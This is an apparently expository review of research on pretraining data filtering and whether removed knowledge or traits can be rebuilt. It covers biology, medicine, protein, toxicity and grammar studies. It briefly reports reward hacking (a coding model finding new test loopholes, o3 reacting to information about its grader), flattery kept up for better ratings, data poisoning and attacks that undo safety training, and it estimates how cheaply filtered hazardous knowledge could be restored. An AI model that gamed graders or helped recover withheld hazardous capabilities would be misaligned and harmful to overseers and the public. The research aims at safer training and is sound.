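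People who expect rerouting answer the objection about habits by arguing that training on long tasks favours the pursuit of ends. Suppose a model has to repair a large program in several hundred steps and gets a reward only if the program works at the end. Partway through, a tool fails or a file is missing. Following a fixed routine would leave the model stuck and unrewarded, but if it finds another way to finish, it earns the reward and training strengthens whatever produced the detour. Because the obstacles differ from task to task, training most consistently strengthens the tendency to get around them.

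Turner and Tadepalli similarly suggest that a training method is more useful if developers can use it to produce many different outcomes, and they speculate that a highly capable system may come to pursue internal goals that depend on the rewards it received. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 offer some support, since the copy with more reinforcement learning adjusted its behaviour more in response to what it had read about its grader.

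But this reply applies only to goals that training rewards. A coding model trained in this way has learned to get programs to pass their tests, so it might find a new loophole whenever developers close one. The same model might still lose a verbal habit for good once developers filter it out. The habit would be harder to remove if it began to serve a rewarded goal. For example, a model might first flatter people because it is imitating its examples, and continue because flattery gets better ratings. Deleting the original examples would then no longer stop the flattery.

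## The view that it depends on how many sources teach the disposition

On this view, withholding experiences is likely to prevent a disposition that a few identifiable experiences teach, but likely only to reroute one that thousands of scattered experiences teach. For example, a language model can learn the date of an obscure battle only from the few documents that mention it, but it can learn sarcasm from almost any large collection of conversations. A developer could therefore hope to keep the model from learning the date, but not from learning sarcasm.

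O'Brien and colleagues reached a version of this view when trying to explain why filtering had worked for biology but not for toxic or other harmful text. In two other groups' experiments, models trained without such text were sometimes easier to push into harmful output than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training.

### Cleaner data and less safe models

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They fine-tuned every model on ordinary conversations and examples of refusing harmful requests, and then on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training of this kind can make models less likely to refuse. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

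| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of milder harmful text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on the worst text also added | 25.1% |
| With moral education also added | 20.0% |

The rewritten text kept the facts but explained the dangers, and the moral education consisted of articles about why certain requests are harmful. These additions had a much larger effect than removing harmful text, which raised the success rate by only five points. Discarding everything scored above 0 may also have deprived the model of useful knowledge.

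Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The researchers then gave the models prompts that included hostile statements about various groups of people, and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

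| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushing the activity away from them as the model writes. The strong steering that gave the 4chan model its score of 2.6 also made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. Weak steering, which gives a fairer comparison, left the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering left the clean model, and did less damage to its predictions.

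Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, adding text optimized to make the models comply. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. With so few requests, that difference could be due to chance. Steered models became more toxic again when 4chan supplied more than 10% of the data.

Before any treatment, the clean model was less toxic than the 4chan model, so withholding toxic text weakened the disposition. But it lowered the toxicity score by only about 8 points out of 50. A model trained on almost no abuse can still continue a hostile passage with more hostility, probably because all kinds of text teach it to match what came before.

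### Why a model might need to know what to avoid

Both groups suggest that a model has to represent harmful content in order to avoid it. Li and colleagues illustrated the idea with a tiny network that had to represent 12 kinds of sequence in only four dimensions, so that some of their representations had to overlap. They defined the entanglement of a feature i as

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

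where each v is a direction of length 1 that stands for a feature inside the network. A value of 0 means that the feature overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it shares a direction with another feature. Rare sequences were the most entangled, and their entanglement fell towards that of the others as the researchers added more examples. If the same thing happens with toxicity, pushing a clean model away from toxic output will also disturb whatever unrelated features share that direction.

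Evidence from larger models is consistent with this. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic text from the internal activity of their Olmo models. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model with 25% 4chan data, and more parts of that model yielded especially accurate classifiers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for facts, such as who runs which company. Models represented these relations in a simple linear form once the paired names had appeared together often enough in the training data.

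Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, then asked when a model should first see this material. They pretrained some models on safe text alone throughout, and others on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of training before adding the rewritten text and refusals. Before any fine-tuning, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling, and the models that first saw the added material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. The amount of safety material can't fully explain this, because the models that received it from the start saw the most of it.

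However, the need to recognize harm matters mainly when developers later teach a model to avoid it. A simpler reason that removing harmful text might not stop a model from complying with harmful requests is that every example of a helpful answer teaches it to do what users ask. Compliance therefore has a huge number of sources that a filter for harmful text wouldn't remove, and developers can't withhold them all and still have a useful assistant.

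### Knowledge and propensity

A need to understand harm could not explain O'Brien and colleagues' own success with biology, so they suggested that the need applies only to propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, and not to precise facts from a few documents.

O'Brien and colleagues called this speculation, but tested part of it on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one filtered and one not. They tried to undo the models' safety training with five passes over 3,900 examples of harmful compliance. The filtered model resisted this only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of harmful compliance. They warned that results from such small models may not apply to large ones.

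Later work only partly supports the hypothesis. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from several studies that filtering out an entire field of science can give lasting protection, while filtering out simple propensities does not. But they also list niche scientific topics among the cases where filtering fails. This fits the hypothesis poorly, because knowledge of a niche topic is precise and should come from very few documents. Perhaps a model that knows the surrounding field needs little help to learn the missing topic.

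Filtering does weaken some propensities. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from the pretraining data, and their model chose the misaligned action in 31% of test scenarios instead of 45%. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes models that became "evil" after fine-tuning on particular datasets, and much less so when retrained without the most influential examples. Rosser and Lee got the same result with reckless financial advice. In both fine-tuning experiments, a limited set of examples taught the propensity, which suggests that the number of sources matters more than whether they teach knowledge or a propensity.

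*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* claims more broadly that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. This claim is easier to defend if the work includes adding data. Maini and colleagues' best results came from data they added, and Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices to 9% by adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems.

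Knowledge can also come from many sources. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed every document that annotators had marked as supporting any of 50 facts. After retraining, accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 points. Some of the most influential documents taught a pattern of answers for a whole type of question. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) rewrote training documents that seemed relevant to particular facts and retrained the model on them. They concluded that existing ways of finding relevant documents don't fully explain what a model knows. A developer may therefore be unable to count the sources in advance.

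### What a leaky filter lets through

Suppose, for illustration, that any one of m documents is enough to teach a trait, and that a filter catches each document with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it catches them all is 0.99 to the power m, which falls as m grows.

| Documents that teach the trait | Chance of catching all of them | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
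| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 |

The same filter that would probably prevent a trait taught by 10 sources is almost certain to fail against one taught by 1,000. To have a 90% chance of catching all 1,000, it could miss only about one document in 9,500.

But one document is rarely enough. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes small models trained on text containing invented facts. Their recall of a fact improved quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. If learning needs this much repetition, a filter that misses 10 out of 1,000 documents that state the fact leaves the model with weak recall at most. But the same filter would miss about 1,000 out of 100,000, and the model would then learn the fact nearly as well as if there were no filter.

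In general, if m documents teach a disposition, learning it takes about k exposures, and the filter misses a share q of those documents, the filter works as long as m × q stays well below k. Traits with few sources are therefore easier to withhold whether learning takes one document or hundreds, though how many sources count as few depends on k.

The size of k therefore matters, and for some behaviours it seems fairly small. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to implant a behaviour in models of very different sizes, however much other text they were trained on. A filter that misses 1% of such documents would let 250 through if the corpus contained 25,000. Naturally occurring documents may teach a behaviour less efficiently than ones written for the purpose, but a larger corpus will usually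 contain more of them.

For this reason, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models need more accurate filters. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to filter out the Spanish. The benefit of filtering shrank quickly once the filter missed a small share of the Spanish text. However, 1% of that text was about 7 million tokens, so this doesn't show that a few stories would have been enough to teach the models Spanish. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more thorough filtering.

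### Where the three views part

The views differ on six questions, and the answers may not be the same for every learner or disposition.

1. Does the removed content stay out? A filter can miss some of it, and a later stage of training can bring it back. The argument for prevention applies only to experiences that the learner really never has.

2. Can the remaining data rebuild it? People who expect rerouting think a capable learner can often work out what is missing. *No Safe Dose* (2026) gives an example from image generators trained only on pictures that a filter had passed as safe. When the pictures came from the real web, 23.1% of the outputs were still unsafe. The researchers attribute this mainly to the generators' ability to combine safe elements, and not to unsafe pictures that the filter missed.

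3. Do traits come in bundles? If flattery belongs to a persona, examples of the persona's other traits may also teach flattery. It would then have far more sources than a count of flattering remarks suggests.

4. Does something still reward the behaviour? A count of documents assumes a fixed supply of lessons. In reinforcement learning, a model that stumbles on a rewarded behaviour once will produce more examples of it, so a single instance could be enough.

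5. Is erasing a disposition the same as never having learned it? If it is, developers can wait until an unwanted disposition appears and then remove it. If erasing only masks the disposition, they have to withhold the experiences from the beginning.

6. Does timing matter? Counting sources treats early and late experiences alike, but Sam and colleagues' results suggest that the order can change what a model learns. There may be periods when an experience has an unusually large effect, in which case withholding it for a short time could be enough to prevent a disposition. It could also mean that a useful disposition never develops properly, even if the learner has the missing experience later.

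## Knowledge left out of pretraining

Factual knowledge is the easiest case for checking whether filtering content out of the training data keeps it out of the model. Exam questions can measure what a model knows, and O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work better on precise facts than on propensities. They tried to train language models that know little about the biology most relevant to weapons but as much as usual about everything else.

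### Filtering out dual-use biology

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then 50 billion tokens richer in science and instructions. Their filter first checked each document for 6,178 technical terms that another language model had extracted from research papers on the unwanted subjects. About 92% of the web pages contained fewer than two of these terms and passed at once. A small classifier then identified which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

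In a test, the list caught about 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The researchers therefore compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter discarded everything the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the later documents. The weak filter handled the web pages the same way but used the classifier on the later documents and removed 5.0% of them.

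| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Dual-use biology, cloze | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

In the cloze version, the model never sees the four possible answers together. The researchers measure the probability it assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice. The filtered models scored close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. They did better on multiple choice, but some of that difference may come from test-taking skill. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original benchmark. The researchers dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, though subtler clues may remain.

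O'Brien and colleagues reported no loss of unrelated abilities. This fits the weak filter well, but the strong filter lowered the general average by half a point and the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, from 44.9% to 43.2%. MMLU includes some biology, which may account for part of the drop.

The researchers tested whether the knowledge was absent or only hard to reach by training the finished models on papers about the unwanted subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the biology knowledge either.

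The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents containing false biology to the last part of pretraining, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned the missing facts.

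### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use the missing information when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They gave their models each question alone (closed-book) and with the abstract, which contained the answer (open-book). The filtered models did well on the open-book questions, as did the unfiltered model.

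So the filter kept out the facts but left the ability to understand and apply them. That ability comes from nearly all text, and no developer would want to remove it. A filtered model with access to a search engine might therefore answer questions on subjects it never studied. The researchers point out that people could use the same search engine themselves, which limits how much the model helps. They also found that a safeguard added after pretraining could stop a model from using the abstract. But none of their defences, alone or combined, worked when they both retrained the model and showed it the abstract.

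A company that runs its model on its own servers could use the same property by connecting the model to a database of the withheld facts only for users it trusts.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard whole pages, although the unwanted facts may take up only a sentence. In the web text Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents contained no medical words, and in the documents their filter flagged, only about half of the words were medical. They therefore built a classifier that labels individual tokens, and used it to train models meant to know little medicine but keep related knowledge of biology. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

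For the largest model, replacing every medical token with a placeholder caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their written answers were often fluent but nonsensical. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one model answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can contribute.

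This ignorance did not make the models harder to control. After some training in refusing medical questions, the model with placeholders refused new ones about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary requests. That seems to conflict with the evidence that a model needs to see toxic text to learn to avoid it. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones to refuse medical questions, while toxic remarks are harder to recognize because they mostly consist of words the model has already seen in other contexts.

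The benefits depend heavily on how accurate the filter is and when it starts. When the researchers switched some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Filtering that started 40% of the way through pretraining was about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a much leakier filter. They wanted to withhold specialized subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics, but labelled only half of the training data, so the filter let through everything relevant in the other half. Models trained on the filtered data predicted text on the excluded subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training.

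### Why the gap grows with model size

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown grew with model size. Roland and colleagues found a similar trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, this time with accurate labels. Filtered models can keep improving even as they fall further behind unfiltered ones, so these results don't necessarily contradict the idea that more capable learners are better at working out what is missing.

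Suppose, for illustration, that an unfiltered model's error on the removed subject falls with training computation C as C^(−α), and a filtered model's error falls more slowly, as C^(−β). Here C is measured in units of the computation at which the two models do equally well. The unfiltered model needs only C^(β/α) to match a filtered model trained with C, so

slowdown = C / C^(β/α) = C^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, the slowdown is the square root of C. Using 100 times as much computation then makes the slowdown ten times larger, even though the filtered model keeps improving.

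Roland and colleagues suggest that the rates may differ because small models mostly learn general features of language, which almost any text can teach. As models grow, more of what they learn about a specialized subject comes from text on that subject, which filtering removes.

The pattern also appears outside human language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns to predict words. According to the paper, the developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viruses or viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full set of proteins and others on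 sets with viral proteins removed.

One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations by effect correlated with laboratory measurements (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). From the smallest models to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Filtering therefore worsened predictions for viral proteins more in the larger models, and had little effect on predictions for other proteins.

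The filtered models still improved on viral proteins, even though they trained on no protein labelled as viral. Their gain was about 36% of the unfiltered models' gain, but with only 31 viral tests, the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. Some of the improvement may have come from non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which this version of the filter left in.

A stricter version removed these close relatives too, but the permitted data could still replace part of the missing experience. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone. This closed 63% of the performance gap with the original unfiltered model on viral proteins, and 33% on a second set of viral tests less closely related to the fine-tuning data. An unfiltered model that received the same fine-tuning also improved and still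 performed better than the filtered one.

### The price of restoring what was removed

Maiwald and colleagues then trained their filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, and measured how much computation each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows the results for predicting amino acids in one group of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The results are ranges because the researchers tested the models at intervals.

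| Parameters | Computation needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |

Even the most expensive recovery would cost only $47 to $79 at current AI chip rental prices. The models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but this loss was about a tenth as large as the gap that retraining closed.

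If the filter was thorough, the model never had the knowledge, and it learns quickly because it already knows a great deal about proteins in general. Needing so little retraining therefore doesn't mean that filtering only hid the knowledge. Filtering can prevent a model from acquiring knowledge and still be a weak safeguard once other people can retrain the model.

The language models from 2025 were no more expensive to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-step run from O'Brien and colleagues' experiment would cost about 50 dollars. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues emphasize that their models resisted retraining up to that point. Even if restoring the performance took several times as many steps, it would still be cheap.

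### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

The studies from 2026 give different answers. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds measurements from models trained without medical text. It uses these models as a baseline for a method that also suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining.

| Study | What it measured | Change as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Retraining as a share of pretraining computation | Fell |
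| Maiwald and colleagues | Retraining as a share of pretraining tokens | Rose |
| Roland and colleagues | Performance after retraining on about 0.5 million tokens | Larger models recovered less |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | Tokens needed | Fell from 0.13 million to 0.10 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, token filter | Tokens needed | Rose from 0.16 million to 0.23 million |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, because the same results could support a claim that recovery gets easier or harder as models grow. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, received nine times as many tokens as their smallest, with 113 million. With the document filter, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell by about a quarter between these sizes. As a share of pretraining tokens, it fell to about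 a twelfth. But the computation needed rose about sevenfold, because each token requires more computation in a larger model.

Maiwald and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of pretraining, so a rise in tokens is also a rise in the share of pretraining. They expected larger models to need fewer tokens. The larger models did learn faster at each step, but they started so much further behind that they needed more tokens overall. This increase is clearest between 150 million and 650 million parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as the 650-million-parameter model, so its 14 to 24 exaFLOPs are equivalent to 3.4 to 5.9 at the smaller size. The smaller model used 4.1 to 4.6, which is within that range, so the number of tokens may not have risen any further.

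Some of the disagreement is probably real. Glarou and Jaggi's two filters gave opposite trends on the same subject. However, they removed a larger share of tokens from their largest model's training data, which may explain some of the increase for the token filter. None of these experiments used models close to the size of the leading ones. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of filtering might instead reverse, if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses or from a few in a prompt.

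### Data may cost more than computing

Since computing is so cheap, the main obstacle to restoring the knowledge may be getting the right data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone with the equipment and skill to retrain a model for 100 steps could easily continue for thousands. But they would also need suitable texts, and the biology papers used in the experiment belong to a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. The researchers therefore suggest that assembling good training data could cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the estimated price of the computing. The biology papers were also fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material, which would probably be harder to obtain.

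This obstacle is much smaller for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. For that reason, Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing the data out of their estimate. They suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as filtering it out of training sets. Their results give this idea some support, since removing certain families of viruses had little effect on how well a model predicted proteins from other families. A model that lacks data on one family apparently can't make up for it by training on the rest.

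Scarce data would give less protection if a model needs only a little of it. About 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, were enough to undo the effect of document filtering on how well Glarou and Jaggi's largest model predicted medical articles. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted about 3,000 times as much text. The two results are hard to compare, because the models differ in size and a model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning enough to pass an exam. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how the effort spent on a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

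Scarcity of training data would offer even less protection against an unwanted habit such as flattery than against specialist knowledge, because anyone can write a few hundred examples of flattery, while specialist facts may be hard to collect.

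## Rules and facts reconstructed from the data that remains

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology didn't infer the missing facts from the rest of the web. Grammar should be much harder to withhold, because the sentences of a language share so much structure. Linguists study this with filtered-corpus training, in which they delete every sentence containing a certain construction, train a new model on what is left, and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the full corpus.

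The test usually consists of minimal pairs, each made up of two sentences that differ only in whether they obey the rule. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. This preference is closer to a disposition than an exam score is, because it describes what the model tends to write.

### A phrase the models had never read

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They deleted all 2,448 that they found in a corpus of about 100 million words, then repeated some other sentences so that the filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same amount of text.

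To pass an item, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four broken versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Misra and Mahowald scored each phrase C as

score(C) = (1/|C|) · log [ p(C | preceding words) / p₀(C) ]

where |C| is the phrase's length, p is the model's probability, and p₀ is the probability that word frequencies alone would predict. This keeps a phrase from winning merely because it is short or uses common words.

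Models trained on the whole corpus passed 70% of the items, and models trained without the construction passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. Ranking the five phrases at random would put the right one first 20% of the time, but 47% is well above that too.

The filter may have missed a few examples, so the researchers tested how much models could learn from a few. They rewrote 300 of the phrases in an ungrammatical order, and the models' scores hardly changed. In another version, they rewrote all the phrases in the order "five beautiful a days". The resulting models passed 37% of the items on that order and about 43% of those on the correct order, which they had never read. They apparently learned more about the correct order from the rest of English than about the wrong order from thousands of direct examples.

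### Removing the relatives too

Misra and Mahowald then looked for the sentences responsible. They removed the construction together with one family of related phrases at a time.

| Also removed | Example | Number removed | Effect on the unseen construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same phrase with "the" | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" and similar | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large |
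| These, plus plural amounts treated as singular | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
| Enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" | | 571,874 | Large |
| Random unrelated text | | 571,874 | Smaller |

Models trained without phrases that treat an amount as a single thing gave unseen examples of the construction a probability 36.5% lower on average. Removing the phrases with "the", which look like the construction's closest relatives, made almost no difference. A developer who guesses which sentences teach a rule could therefore easily delete the wrong ones.

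One fairly crude source was that adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, which by itself favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". The researchers removed the families separately, so their results don't show whether a model would still learn the construction if it had read none of them.

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to 15 grammatical rules, using a small Wikipedia corpus. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which built on that work, reports that removing the direct evidence generally had modest effects. But some of the filters were narrow. The passive filter removed only passives that contained words from the test, so the model still trained on many others.

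Dai and colleagues wanted to find the indirect evidence without guessing what it was. They trained models with 67 million parameters on the same text and estimated how strongly each sentence supported the models' grammatical preferences. The estimate refines the inner product that measures how an update on one example affects another. For each rule, they set the direct examples aside, took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained without them.

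Removing the sentences that supported a rule lowered accuracy on that rule by 3 to 44 percentage points more than removing similar sentences at random, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that supported some other rule typically lowered it by only 0.3 points, so the sentences supporting the rule were not just generally useful.

One test item is a choice between "themselves" and "itself" at the end of a sentence about a lot of patients "who can sell some couch". The influential sentences for this rule included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The filter didn't count it as direct evidence because, although it has a plural subject and a matching pronoun, there is no clause between them. This pattern was common, and for a typical rule, the influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions at 4.7 times the rate of random ones.

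Dai and colleagues found that, for five rules with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 indirect sentences did more harm than removing 60,000 direct ones. The comparison is tilted toward the indirect sentences, because they chose those for their influence and picked the direct ones at random. They never removed both kinds completely, so their experiment shows what supports a rule but not what it would take to prevent a rule from being learned.

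### Rules that barely appeared

These experiments bear on an old argument in linguistics, the poverty of the stimulus. Children learn some rules for which they seem to hear too little evidence, so many linguists have concluded that part of grammar must be innate. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested four of these rules using about as much text as a young child hears in speech.

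- Questions: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is correct, but moving "did" to the front instead of "will" is not.
- Islands: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is correct, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- Binding: in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word can't be "himself".
- "Wanna": "When do you wanna laugh?" is correct, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

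The researchers removed the direct examples from one set of corpora and put them back at their natural rate in another. The table gives the accuracy of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Rule | 10 million words, examples removed | 50 million words, examples removed | 50 million words, examples restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 54.1% |
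| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 75.2% |

Yang and colleagues point out that the filtered models beat chance on all four rules with only 10 million words. But 53.8% on a two-way choice is barely above chance, and restoring the examples of questions made almost no difference. Even models trained on 100 million unfiltered words scored 51.9%. Filtering had little effect here because the models learned little even from unfiltered text.

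Binding is better evidence of reconstruction. The filtered models improved with more training text, and at 50 million words they did at least as well as models whose data included the direct examples. The "wanna" results can't show the effect of removing direct examples, because the corpus contained none. Yang and colleagues suggest that filtering may have helped there by making sentences with "wanna" a larger share of the questions that remained.

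The experiments in *Under the Influence* used far more text, up to 5.6 billion tokens, and filtering did much more damage.

| Rule | Correct and incorrect examples | Whole corpus | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Negative polarity | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% |
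| Word order after "which" | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% |

Accuracy on three of the four rules fell to about chance or below. The filters for reflexives and negative polarity deleted every sentence containing the words in question, so this result may not contradict the earlier ones. A model trained without "himself" or "herself" has no basis for choosing between them. Patil and colleagues' filter deleted reflexives only in certain structures and left simple sentences like the one about ESPN. A model can generalize from a word's remaining uses to a pattern that was removed, but it has very little to generalize from when every use of the word is gone.

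The model still learned the rule about "there", perhaps because the filter missed some relevant sentences. In a check of 100 sentences, it caught only 78% of those it should have. The filter for word order after "which" caught only 62%, yet accuracy on that rule fell. Even the model trained on unfiltered data had barely learned that rule, however. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so small differences may be noise.

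In a 2024 study summarized in *Under the Influence*, Oba and colleagues got a more clearly negative result. They inserted invented words into the training text rather than filtering it. They trained some models on direct examples, in which an invented word was the subject of "loves herself", and others on indirect examples, in which the phrase "helping the child" came between the word and the verb. The models learned from the direct examples but failed to generalize from the indirect ones.

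Nothing else in English indicates whether an invented noun goes with "herself" or "himself", so the model can learn this only from the inserted sentences. The missing construction, "a beautiful five days", had tens of thousands of related examples. A model that can reconstruct a rule from many related patterns may still be unable to infer an arbitrary detail from a few awkward clues.

### Facts that survive their own removal

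Facts are often arbitrary in the same way, yet models still learn some from filtered data. *Under the Influence* trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on relations such as which city is a country's capital. It counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings, usually out of dozens of candidates. It then deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of a learned fact, as well as sentences that mentioned only one half unless that name was very common, before retraining the model.

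The original model had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported reasonably well. The filtered model still got 398 of those 659 right, or 60%. It may have guessed some of them from people's names. For example, a model that has read about many people with Polish names could guess that another was born in Warsaw.

But the filtered model also got 158 facts right that the original had got wrong, without being trained on anything new about them. The researchers think this happened because filtering weakened some competing answers. A model trained on less text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to answer Prague. Some of the 398 facts that survived filtering may therefore be good guesses rather than reconstructed knowledge.

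### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that no training document states. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model must combine many observations, and out of context because those observations appear in training, not in the prompt.

In the main example, the fine-tuning data refer to Paris only as "City 50337". One document gives its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, and another gives its distance from Santiago as 11,800 km. A person with a globe could work out which city this is. Each distance places it on a circle centred on the known city, and the two circles cross at no more than two points, so a further distance or a compass direction is usually enough to identify it.

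The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 documents about five disguised cities, each giving one distance or direction to another city. To make the disguised cities harder to identify, they added random errors of up to 200 km and used only other cities at least 2,000 km away. When asked to name each disguised city without first reasoning in writing, the model answered correctly 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the other four from nearby countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

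The model had probably identified the cities during training rather than while answering. A model without this fine-tuning did no better when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents into its prompt.

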